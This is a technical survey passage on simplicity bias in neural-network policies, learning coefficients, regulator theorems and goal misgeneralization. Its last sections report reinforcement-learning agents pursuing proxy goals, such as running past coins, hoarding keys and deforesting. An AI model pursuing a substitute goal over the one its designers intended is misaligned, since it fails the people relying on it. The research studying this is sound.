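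They average this sum over many pairs of data points and call it the *effective degree*. A polynomial with a coefficient of 2 on its first-degree term and 0.5 on its third-degree term has an effective degree of 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

Across 27 training setups for an image classifier, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Replacing the real images with random noise weakened the correlation slightly, and penalizing complexity along paths through the noise during training worked poorly. This suggests a network's behavior near realistic inputs matters more for its performance than its behavior elsewhere. But an agent's realistic inputs come from its environment, so effective degree measured on them also depends on the environment.

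### Policies with probabilities

Kolmogorov complexity applies to finite strings, while many policies consist of real-valued probabilities. To define K(π) for such a policy, a researcher has to choose:

- how finely to round the observations, if they are continuous
- how finely to round the actions, such as the force of a motor
- how finely to round the probability of each action
- how much of its history the policy can use, if the agent has a memory

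A stochastic policy on the board has 45 independent probabilities. Listing them at 8 bits each takes 360 bits, compared with 30 bits for a deterministic policy.

The precision also affects which policies look simple. A policy that chooses all four moves with equal probability has a short description at any precision, but random weights almost never produce probabilities of exactly 0.25. If the researcher rounds to the nearest sixteenth, every policy whose probabilities are within about 0.03 of 0.25 is counted as the uniform policy. At 12 bits of precision, small deviations from 0.25 remain after rounding, and listing them can take up to 540 bits. Nearly all the probability assigned to the uniform policy under coarser rounding then goes to policies that behave almost identically but have much longer descriptions.

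Researchers could instead record only the most probable action for each observation. This makes the policy deterministic, but it treats an agent that goes right 51% of the time like one that goes right 99% of the time. Researchers could also supply the agent's random numbers as extra observations. This also makes the policy deterministic, and it loses no information, but the random numbers become noise from the environment.

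### Architectures without the bias

The bound's constant is small for any architecture with a short description, but some of these architectures don't usually produce simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of small two-input networks. They evaluated each network on a grid to produce a grayscale image of its function, then measured the image's complexity by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel–Ziv compressibility. The three measures agreed closely.

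Nearly all networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, computed simple functions regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Several other components also mattered:

- *Residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth.
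- *Layer normalization*, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size.
- Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity.
- The number of units per layer had no effect.

Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves with a uniform spread of frequencies. With random weights, its functions looked like white noise. It could be trained but was useless in practice.

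A deep tanh network with large weights takes no longer to describe than a ReLU network, so the bound is almost the same for both. Complex functions can still dominate in the tanh network because there are so many of them, as they did in the weakly biased classifiers. When random policies are simple, it is therefore because of particular design choices rather than a property of neural networks in general.

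These choices also affect trained networks. In one test, networks had to decide whether a sum of integers, taken modulo 10, 7 or 4, fell in the lower half of its range. A smaller modulus makes the answer change more often. ReLU networks fit the training data for all three moduli but worked on new data only for modulus 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers adjusted a multiplier that controls how complex a function they tend to learn. An agent whose best action changes with every small change in its observations may likewise need a network with a weaker simplicity bias.

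The complexity of a random network helps predict the complexity of a trained one. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture causes both. When they initialized a simplicity-biased network with weights that encoded a complex function, training didn't lead to a complex solution.

### SimBa

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, where larger networks often perform worse than smaller ones. SimBa is a network design with three main components:

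1. *Observation normalization* rescales each input using its mean and variance over all the observations so far.
2. *Residual blocks* let information pass straight from input to output, and apply layer normalization before each nonlinear step.
3. *Final layer normalization* keeps the signals on a consistent scale before the network outputs an action or a prediction.

To measure simplicity bias, they adapted the frequency measure from *Neural Redshift*. Let f̃(k) be the amplitude of frequency k in the image of a network's function. The function's complexity is the average frequency, weighted by amplitude:

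c(f) = Σ k × f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k).

The *simplicity score* of an architecture is the average of 1/c(f) over 100 random sets of weights. A function with 90% of its amplitude at frequency 0 and 10% at frequency 2 has a complexity c(f) of 0.2, so 1/c(f) is 5.

Most of the tests used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains an *actor*, which computes the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts the return. On difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, adding residual connections to a standard network raised the average return by 50 points. Adding layer normalization raised it by 150, and combining all the components raised it by 550. The full combination also had the highest simplicity score. On three humanoid tasks, the standard network got worse and SimBa got better as the number of weights grew from 0.1 million to 17 million.

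SimBa also improved two other algorithms on the difficult tasks, by 480 and 170 points. Across 51 tasks in three benchmarks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat most leading methods while using less computation. The exception was one benchmark where a competing method did better but used 2.5 times as much computation.

These results show that the design works, but not that it works because the policy is simple. Across 12 architectures with nearly the same number of weights, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54. With so few data points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.85. Most of the architectures are variants of SimBa, so they are not independent.

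Observation normalization doesn't fit the pattern, because removing it raised the simplicity score but substantially lowered the return. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score doesn't reflect its benefit because the test inputs are spread evenly, while real observations are not. Among architectures that use observation normalization, the correlation is 0.79. That may be a fairer comparison, but it excludes the cases that fit the pattern worst.

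The score is also a weak proxy for the simplicity of a trained policy. It is measured on an untrained network with two inputs between −100 and 100, while the simulated bodies have many more sensors. Most of the gains from larger networks also came from enlarging the critic, while enlarging the actor, which computes the policy, tended to reduce performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the actor may have a simpler function to learn.

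SimBa's components affect more than simplicity. On the difficult tasks, SimBa had far fewer inactive units than a standard network, which suggests it could still learn late in training. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar side effects when they removed a random share of SimBa's connections before training. In networks with about 109 million weights, this raised returns by up to 40% on some tasks. It also raised the simplicity score by 0.3 to 0.4, while switching from the standard network to SimBa raised it by 0.5. But the sparse networks also had more varied internal representations, fewer inactive units and less conflict between the weight updates from different examples, any of which could explain the higher returns.

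Without sparsity, SimBa's performance fell when the network was made wider than about twice its default width. In *Neural Redshift*, width had no effect on complexity. If the same is true of SimBa, a lack of simplicity bias can't explain why the wider networks did worse.

### Changing complexity directly

A stronger test is to change the policy's complexity and measure the effect on return. Zhang and colleagues penalized the actor network's effective degree during training. They trained agents with PPO on 500 levels of each of four games from Procgen, a benchmark with automatically generated levels, and tested them on new levels. The penalty led to higher final returns in three games and faster learning in the fourth.

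This is the most direct evidence that simplicity in the policy helps an agent, because the researchers changed the actor and not the critic. The evidence is limited to four games, with three training runs per setup. The penalty might also work by shrinking all of the network's outputs, which lowers effective degree. Smaller outputs usually make an agent's choices more random, and this could improve exploration even if the policy's overall pattern stayed the same.

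Zhang and colleagues also note that the penalty can backfire if a simple feature is easy to learn but unreliable. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks where simplicity is a handicap. They had an algorithm design an activation function for each task, choosing the one that performed best on held-out data. For image classification, the best functions improved little on ReLU and often resembled it. For predicting numbers, analyzing tables and learning arithmetic rules, the new functions worked better than ReLU, and the gains generally came with more complex solutions. A single function designed for 22 arithmetic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% with ReLU to 61.5%.

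Teney and colleagues did not test agents, although they cite earlier studies suggesting that a preference for smooth functions may be suboptimal in reinforcement learning. SimBa's results suggest that simplicity helps a critic, although one might expect a critic to benefit from more complexity because it predicts numbers. This may be because a critic learns from data that change as the agent improves, so fitting the early data too closely can do lasting harm.

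### Whether simple policies deserve preference

Random weights can be more likely to produce simple policies than complex ones, even when the simple policies perform badly. Whether an agent's designer should prefer simple policies is a separate question. People sometimes describe it as the search for an *instrumental* version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

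Probability theory justifies the principle for beliefs, because probabilities must sum to 1 and there are far too many complex hypotheses for each to have a substantial share. Returns don't have to sum to a fixed total, so discovering that one policy earns more doesn't reduce what another earns. If a short rule and an arbitrary table of moves take the agent along the same path, they earn the same return, and someone who knows the environment exactly has no reason to prefer the rule.

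Simplicity can still matter indirectly. Hernández-Orallo's argument about action sequences also applies to policies, so some optimal policy is at most about as complex as the environment. A designer who expects the environment to be simple should therefore expect a simple policy to be among the best, though finding it might take an impossible amount of computation. This reason to prefer simple policies depends entirely on a belief about the environment. In a maze with arbitrary walls, for example, the fastest route may have no short description.

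Limited data provide another reason. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that a designer tests N policies on m independent runs each. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that all the estimated returns are within

√(ln(40N) / 2m)

of their true values. With 1,000 runs each, the margin is about 0.09 for the million or so policies under 20 bits, but 0.59 for 2^1000 policies. With so many candidates, the apparent winner may just have been lucky.

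The guarantee depends on the number of candidates, though, not their simplicity, so any million policies chosen in advance would have the same margin of error. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* raises this objection to similar results for classification rules, which don't depend on a special definition of simplicity, although they seem to. To justify favoring simple policies, one also has to assume that good policies are often simple.

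This assumption is reasonable when the environment changes, as when an agent has to solve many different mazes. A memorized route can be the fastest way through one maze but is useless in the next. "Keep your right hand on the wall" is slower, but it works in any maze whose walls are all connected to the outside. The memorized route is therefore better only if the maze never changes. The Procgen result fits this account, since the agents faced new levels.

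Simple policies can also help an agent when other agents respond to its policy. A simple rule makes it easier for others to predict the agent and rely on its commitments. It also leaves fewer unclear cases for an opponent to exploit than a rule with many exceptions.

The right amount of simplicity also depends on how much data there is. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised learning as choosing the shortest total description, which is the rule plus the corrections needed to reproduce the data. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits and needs 0.3 bits of correction per example, while another takes 200 bits and needs 0.1. The simpler rule gives the shorter total up to 900 examples, and after that the more complex one does. Marty and colleagues found that networks changed which features they relied on in the same order as an ideal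 compressor would. More data could stop a network from relying on a trivial shortcut, but less data could keep it from learning a complex and unreliable cue.

An agent's policy also influences which examples it collects. If a simple policy keeps the agent in one room, it may never gather the data that would favor a better policy.

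## How training brings the environment back in

Random weights contain no information about the environment, so a designer can study their bias toward simple policies without knowing where the agent will act. Training removes this independence because it favors weights whose policies earn high returns, and a policy's return depends on the environment. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights can learn very different policies if they are trained in different mazes.

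### A posterior over weights

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study this selection with an idealized learner. The learner starts with a probability distribution over weights, φ(w), known as the *prior*. It then collects n trajectories and moves probability toward weights with low regret. The regret G(w) is the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the policy with weights w. The new distribution, the *posterior*, is

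p(w|data) ∝ exp(−n Gₙ(w)) × φ(w),

where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of G(w) from the n trajectories. If one policy's regret is 0.1 lower than another's, then 100 trajectories multiply the odds in its favor by about e^10, or 22,000.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the exponential factor would be the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Rewards are not probabilities, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory that treats a cost as the negative logarithm of a probability. The units of reward therefore matter. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the posterior favors it ten times as strongly on a logarithmic scale.

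### What cancels and what remains

The learner has to estimate the regret of weights that it has never run, using trajectories from other weights. Suppose that an agent with weights v produced the trajectory τ. To estimate the regret of weights w, the learner multiplies τ's regret by an *importance weight*, which is the probability of τ under w divided by its probability under v. Both probabilities contain the same environment factors, which cancel:

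p(τ|w) / p(τ|v) = [π_w(a₀|s₀) / π_v(a₀|s₀)] × [π_w(a₁|s₁) / π_v(a₁|s₁)] × …

Suppose an agent on the four-by-four board reaches the reward in six moves. If each move had probability 0.5 under the old weights and has probability 0.6 under the new ones, the importance weight is 1.2^6, or about 3. Calculating this doesn't require the positions of the walls.

The environment still matters through the other factor, the regret of the trajectory, and it also affects which trajectories the agent can collect. On the open board, the policy "go right; at the right-hand edge, go up" has no regret. If the third cell of the bottom row is blocked, the policy earns nothing, while a route around the block still earns 0.59, so the policy's regret is 0.59. The block doesn't change the policy's simplicity or its prior probability, but 100 trajectories now reduce its odds against the better route by a factor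 of about e^59.

### The local learning coefficient

A solution's regret and how much its weights can change before that regret rises noticeably together determine where the posterior concentrates.

Some weight vectors near a solution have regret within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). For example, if regret rises with the square of any change in k of the weights and doesn't depend on the others, then λ = k/2. If 10 weights matter, λ is 5, and making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^10. If 20 weights matter, the factor is 10^20. A solution with a lower LLC is simpler in the sense that it takes fewer precise settings to specify.

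A change to the weights can leave the regret unchanged either because many weights encode the same policy or because the policy changes in a way that doesn't affect the return. The second case depends on the environment, so the LLC depends on both the parameter-policy map and the environment. For example, if an agent on the board always starts in the bottom-left corner, its moves in the nine cells off its path don't matter as long as it stays on the path. If it starts in a random cell, those moves do matter, and λ would normally be higher for an optimal policy.

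### When a complex policy overtakes a simple one

Elliott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability of a small region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where

F = nG + λ log n

plus terms that grow more slowly than log n. The logarithm is natural, and G here is the regret estimated from the data. F is the *free energy*, a name from physics, and the posterior favors regions where it is low. The prior adds only a constant to F, so its influence fades as n grows. The architecture continues to have an influence through λ.

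The regret term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first and lose later. Let δG be the amount by which its regret exceeds that of a more complex policy, and let δλ be the amount by which its LLC is lower. The two policies are equally probable at the switching point n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ/δG.

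With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.1, the switch comes after about 9,100 trajectories. If the complex policy's advantage is only 0.01, it takes about 117,000. If the two policies have equal regret, the simpler one stays ahead.

The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. In the first example, every additional 100 trajectories near the switching point multiply the odds of the better policy by about 7,000. Elliott and colleagues therefore expect real training to move between plateaus, with regret dropping suddenly as the LLC rises.

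### A mouse looking for cheese

The researchers tested this prediction on a 13 × 13 grid whose outer cells are walls, leaving 11 × 11 cells for a mouse and a piece of cheese. The network takes the whole grid as input and moves the mouse. Reaching the cheese on step T gives a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor. The cheese appears in a random cell in a fraction α of the runs, and in the other runs it appears in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

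They trained convolutional networks with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The networks' policies fell into several phases:

- Phase 1: move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- Phase 2a: take a shortest path to the top-left corner and ignore the cheese.
- Phase 2b: take a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on such a path.
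- Phase 3: take a shortest path to the cheese.

Training usually stayed at phases 1 and 2b for a long time and moved between them quickly. The researchers also measured the LLC in 25 networks with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, chosen because these settings most often produced two transitions. The LLC rose sharply as the regret fell.

| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
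| 2: to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3: to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

To estimate the LLC, a program takes random steps through the weights near a trained network, favoring weights with low regret. It then multiplies the average increase in regret by a constant, here 1,000. An estimate of 28 means that the sampled networks' return was about 0.03 lower on average than the trained network's, and an estimate of 329 means it was about 0.33 lower. The highest possible return is 1, so a loss of 0.33 means that nearby changes to the weights severely damaged the cheese-seeking policy. The estimates depend on how far the steps can move from the trained network, so their order is more informative than their exact size.

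Changing where the cheese appears changed the phases. When the cheese is always in the corner, running to the corner is optimal, and the network never learns to look for cheese elsewhere, which matters for predicting an agent's goals. When the cheese's location is completely random, the phases that favor the corner don't appear. The architecture is the same in both cases, so predicting these differences requires information about the environment as well as a bias toward simple policies.

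### How well the timing fits

Elliott and colleagues also recorded when the transitions happened for 12 combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs each. Phase 1 always began early. The number of weight updates before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b closely followed the formula

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

with an error of at most 9.1%. At α = 0.6, this gives about 740 updates for γ = 0.97 and 990 for γ = 0.98. A later switch at higher γ fits the theory. When γ is close to 1, wasted moves cost little, so δG is smaller and the better policy needs more data to overtake.

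The effect of α is harder to explain. The formula gives a later transition when the cheese is more often away from the corner. But Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α increases the incentive to leave phase 1, which should make δG larger and the switch earlier. Either δλ also changed, or gradient descent was slow for a reason the idealized learner doesn't capture. The experiment therefore supports the order of the phases better than it supports the switching formula's predictions of their timing.

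### LLC and description length

All four kinds of policy have short descriptions. "Move toward the cheese" takes only slightly more code than "move up or left at random", yet its LLC estimate is almost 12 times as high. The LLC also fell gradually late in phase 3, while the policy barely changed. The LLC measures how a particular network's weights relate to regret, whereas K(π) is the length of the shortest possible description of the policy, so the rise in the LLC in this experiment is not evidence that K(π) rose by a similar factor.

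In the argument from random weights, the bound on policies limits the probability of a policy with a high K(π), while the free energy formula penalizes solutions that occupy a small volume of a particular network's weight space. A policy with a short program may therefore still need many precise weights if the architecture doesn't suit it.

### Limits of the theory

The main theorem requires that no possible run earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This condition holds if transitions are deterministic and some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy. A slot machine whose best bet pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise violates it, because the best expected return is 0.5 but a lucky run earns 1. The condition allows some random transitions, but Elliott and colleagues say that going beyond it will require new techniques.

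Suboptimal policies must also meet a condition that limits how much the regret estimates vary near the solution. The condition on returns guarantees this only for optimal policies. Neither phase 1 nor phase 2b is optimal here, so the explanation of a switch from phase 1 to phase 2b depends on checking this condition separately.

No one has proved that gradient descent follows the posterior. The idealized learner can jump to any region with low free energy, while gradient descent has to get there in small steps and may get stuck. Elliott and colleagues use the posterior to make predictions and leave the mathematical link as an open problem.

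The evidence also comes from one small task with simple rules. The grid has no arbitrary walls for the network to memorize, so the experiment doesn't show how the LLC of a good policy changes as K(E) grows.

### How much an optimal policy reveals about its environment

If training fits a policy to its environment, the policy must contain information about that environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* shows that an observer with a uniform prior learns n log₂ m bits about the environment from an optimal deterministic policy, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. For 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits.

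The proof shows that every policy has the same chance of being the best one:

1. Take any two policies and any environment. In each state where the policies choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions.
2. The second policy now produces the same behavior in the new environment as the first did in the old one. If the first was optimal before the swap, the second is optimal after it.
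3. The swap doesn't change how likely an environment is, so the two policies are optimal equally often.
4. Ties for the best policy have probability zero, because they require exact coincidences among the transition probabilities.
5. Each of the m^n policies is therefore the best with probability 1/m^n, and identifying it provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits.

The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. It covers total, discounted and long-run average reward, apart from a minor exception for one-step runs. The prior can be non-uniform, as long as relabeling the actions doesn't change it.

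A plain list of the policy's actions is also 200 bits long, so every bit in the list gives information about the environment. But the list captures only a tiny part of the environment, since specifying the transition probabilities takes 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 real numbers.

Step 5 also implies that a preference for simple policies doesn't help the designer find the best one if every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Optimal policies are then usually as complex as policies chosen at random, and fewer than one in a million has a description shorter than 180 bits.

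Realistic environments are much more regular than most worlds in the uniform prior, where every action can lead to any state, with unrelated probabilities. In the cheese experiment, the same formula would give 14,520 × 2 = 29,040 bits, but a rule of a few lines is optimal. The position of the cheese varies from run to run, but the agent can see it and doesn't have to remember it. Ties are also common, because two moves are equally good whenever the mouse and the cheese are in different rows and columns. There are therefore 2^12,100 optimal deterministic policies.

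Prior knowledge also reduces how much an observer can learn from a policy. Suppose the observer knows everything about the four-by-four board except which of the 14 cells between start and reward is blocked, if any. That leaves 15 possibilities, so the observer can learn at most log₂ 15 bits (about 3.9) from any policy.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, has no memory, and acts optimally. It doesn't establish how much information a nearly optimal policy provides about the environment, though nearly optimal policies are more relevant to trained networks. An agent that can pursue many goals may reveal much more. *Calculating Mutual Information* describes earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which showed that an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that performs well on a wide enough range of goals.

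### Good regulators and models

The idea that successful control requires knowledge of the environment is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it controls. A regulator here is anything that keeps a system's outcomes within a narrow range.

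The theorem behind this claim uses "model" in a weak sense. It establishes that the best and simplest regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that responds to random changes in the outside temperature. A table that assigns an amount of heating to each temperature could satisfy the theorem without describing how heat moves through a house. John Wentworth, quoted in the same article, objects that the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them.

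Control engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which applies most clearly to linear systems. A controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For instance, to hold a room at exactly its target temperature despite a constant loss of heat, a controller needs a component that accumulates past errors. An on/off thermostat has no such component, so the temperature keeps rising and falling around the target.

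In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a broader but weaker result. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this result to explain how simple artificial creatures can perform tasks with no apparent model. Success at a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy contains a detailed description of its environment.

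### The Algorithmic Regulator

Giulio Ruffini tries to measure the shared information in *The Algorithmic Regulator* by applying the coding theorem to a world W and a regulator R together. Both are deterministic programs. They interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a record x, such as a series of room temperatures. The mutual algorithmic information

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. Ruffini defines a good regulator as one that makes the record simpler than it would be with the regulator switched off. The reduction in complexity is Δ. If the temperature record takes 1,000 bits with the thermostat off and 200 with it on, Δ is 800.

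The argument has four steps:

1. Let coin flips generate the joint program. A pair (W,R) then has a probability of about 2^(−K(W,R)), and by the coding theorem the record x has a total probability of about 2^(−K(x)). Given x, the pair's probability is therefore about 2^(K(x)−K(W,R)).
2. Replace K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. As before, K(W) is at least the complexity of the "off" record, which is K(x) + Δ, apart from a constant.
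4. Substitute this and drop K(R), which can only lower the probability. The result is P(W,R|x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R)−Δ), where C is a constant.

A particular pair with a large Δ and little shared information is therefore improbable. This bound is sound, but Ruffini then infers the much stronger bound that all pairs with M(W:R) ≤ Δ − k have a total probability of at most about 2^(−k). Under this stronger bound, the thermostat would have only about a one in a million chance of sharing less than 780 bits with its world.

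The stronger bound doesn't follow, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all pairs with little shared information, and there may be an enormous number of them. An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows that the bound is false. Suppose a world stores an arbitrary 100-bit string and prints it unless the regulator sends a 1, in which case it prints 100 zeros. A regulator that always sends a 1 reduces the record's complexity by about 100 bits in most such worlds, but it shares almost no information with the stored string.

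Each of these pairs has a probability of about 2^(−100), up to a constant factor, as the sound bound allows. But there are 2^100 possible strings, so the pairs' total probability doesn't shrink as the strings get longer. The stronger bound would limit this total to about 2^(−100).

A related theorem in the appendix has a similar error. It states that, given an output x, the probability that a program of length b produced it halves with each extra bit of b. The proof allows up to about 2^(b−K(x)) programs of that length, each with a probability of about 2^(K(x)−b). Their product is constant, so the proof does not show a decline. The journal version of *The Algorithmic Regulator*, published in February 2026, keeps both claims.

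### A random world or a fixed one

Even the sound bound applies to a different situation from training. Ruffini draws the world and the regulator together from a distribution that favors short joint descriptions, and so already favors regulators that match their worlds. In training, a learner faces one fixed world, and its starting weights are independent of it.

Suppose a maze takes 200 bits to describe and a controller stores the entire map. The controller also takes about 200 bits to describe on its own, but only a few given the maze, since a short program can copy the map. It is therefore quite probable under Ruffini's distribution once the maze is fixed. Under random weights, its probability is at most about 2^(−200), apart from the terms for the architecture and encoding. Training has to make up the difference using rewards from the maze.

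### When trained policies are simple

How much training that takes can be estimated by combining the bound on policies with the idealized learner. Suppose that random weights produce each policy with probability 2^(−K(π)), ignoring constants, and that the learner knows each policy's regret. After n trajectories, the posterior probability of a policy is proportional to

2^(−K(π)) × e^(−nG(π)).

A policy whose regret is lower by δG therefore gains δG/ln 2 bits of probability over its rival with each trajectory, or about 0.14 bits if δG is 0.1. At that rate, a controller whose description is 200 bits longer than a simple rule's would overtake the rule after about 1,390 trajectories. This estimate uses description length instead of the LLC, so it won't match the switching formula, but it has the same trade-off between complexity and regret.

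A claim that trained policies are simple therefore needs to specify the environment and the amount of training. If several policies earn the same return, the idealized learner keeps its original preference for the simple ones, however long it trains. If extra detail raises the return, enough training overrides that preference. For example, a policy trained for a long time in a fixed maze with arbitrary walls may contain hundreds of bits about the walls, while in the cheese experiment a short rule remains optimal regardless of the amount of training.

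The same calculation suggests that a single policy may be detailed in some situations and simple in others. Suppose a 200-bit improvement raises the return by 0.1, but only in situations that arise in one trajectory out of 100. The average regret then falls by 0.001, and the improvement takes about 139,000 trajectories to overtake the simple rule. If gradient descent behaves similarly, training will fit a policy closely to the common parts of its environment long before it overcomes the initial bias in the rare ones.

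## From simple policies to goals

Suppose the reward on the four-by-four board is a piece of cheese, and the agent observes both its own cell and the cheese's. During training, the cheese is always in the top-right corner. The policies "go to the top-right corner" and "go to the cheese" then make the same moves from every starting cell, as long as they choose between equally short routes in the same way. If the cheese later appears in the top-left corner, an agent with the "go to the cheese" policy reaches it, while an agent with the other policy still goes to the top-right corner and misses it.

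### Identical trajectories, different goals

In training, the two policies produce the same trajectories and earn the same returns, so a bias toward simple trajectories can't favor either one. Each trajectory has a single complexity, and its probability already includes every policy that produces it. This is true even in a very simple environment, where the bound on trajectories works best.

A bias toward simple policies can distinguish between policies that behave identically in training, because they are different functions. The agent and the cheese can occupy 16 × 15 = 240 combinations of cells, and training covers only the 15 with the cheese in the top-right corner. A policy's moves in the other 225 don't affect its training return, so 450 bits of the policy are left undetermined. Nearly all of these 4^225 policies make arbitrary moves when the cheese is elsewhere.

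If a trained agent still heads purposefully for one place, the reward alone can't explain it, so the architecture or the training algorithm must have favored orderly policies. If the cheese rule takes ten more bits than the corner rule, and random weights produce each with a probability near its bound, the corner rule is about 1,000 times as likely. For the idealized learner, more training on the same levels doesn't change this ratio, because the two rules have equal regret.

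### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built this kind of ambiguity into simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in a random place, agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. They missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they didn't ignore it completely. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

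The researchers also made the end wall passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall". But the critic, trained in the same process, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It predicted the highest returns when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions.

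In a maze game, agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner still used location as a guide, unless the region was quite large. In a second maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for the chests. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, they played levels with twice as many keys as chests, and went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

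Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitute goals that use simpler features than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback. They didn't measure simplicity, and they attribute the result with the keys to frequent feedback.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe cases where the possible goals lie on a spectrum. In Monster Gridworld, agents gain a point for each apple, lose one when a monster catches them, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Monsters were almost always present during 25-step training runs, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step test runs, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. "Always prefer shields" is a shorter rule than "prefer shields while there are monsters", but the agent's behavior fell between the two. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which included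 periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step runs.

In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are left. The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of a world that never reset. At first it learned to chop even when few trees remained, and most copies lost all their trees. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer.

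This progression from an indiscriminate rule to one with a threshold fits a simplicity bias, but the rewards can explain it too. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was good enough to destroy the forest, it got more reward by holding back. Shah and colleagues measured how strongly the agent was drawn to trees, not how complex its policy was. They say their account doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn, although they expect its *inductive biases* (built-in preferences among solutions that fit the training data) to make one goal much more likely.

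### How often training must tell the goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute. In one game, a mouse searched mazes for cheese, which was in the top-left corner except in a fraction α of levels. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless α was at least about 10%. In a similar game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, an α of 1% was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish instead.

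Their first theorem explains why rare levels may have little effect on training. If returns range from 0 to 1, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops within α of the best possible return may therefore produce a policy with the wrong goal. The theorem proves only that this is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of it, and they didn't measure how simple the two goals are.

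The switching formula from Elliott and colleagues adds a bias toward simpler policies. Suppose the corner policy's LLC is 200 lower than the cheese policy's, and the corner policy loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level. The idealized learner then switches to the cheese policy after about 43,000 trajectories if α is 10%, and after about 6.3 million if α is 0.1%. Longer training helped a little in the dish experiment. At an α of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps, but at lower values much of the problem remained even after 1.5 billion steps.

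Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by training the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which searches for levels where the current policy has high regret. In the corner mazes, every version of this method overcame the problem at an α of 1%. A version that could move the cheese when it edited levels succeeded even when α was zero. The network design was the same throughout, so the choice of levels changed the goal without changing the architecture's bias.

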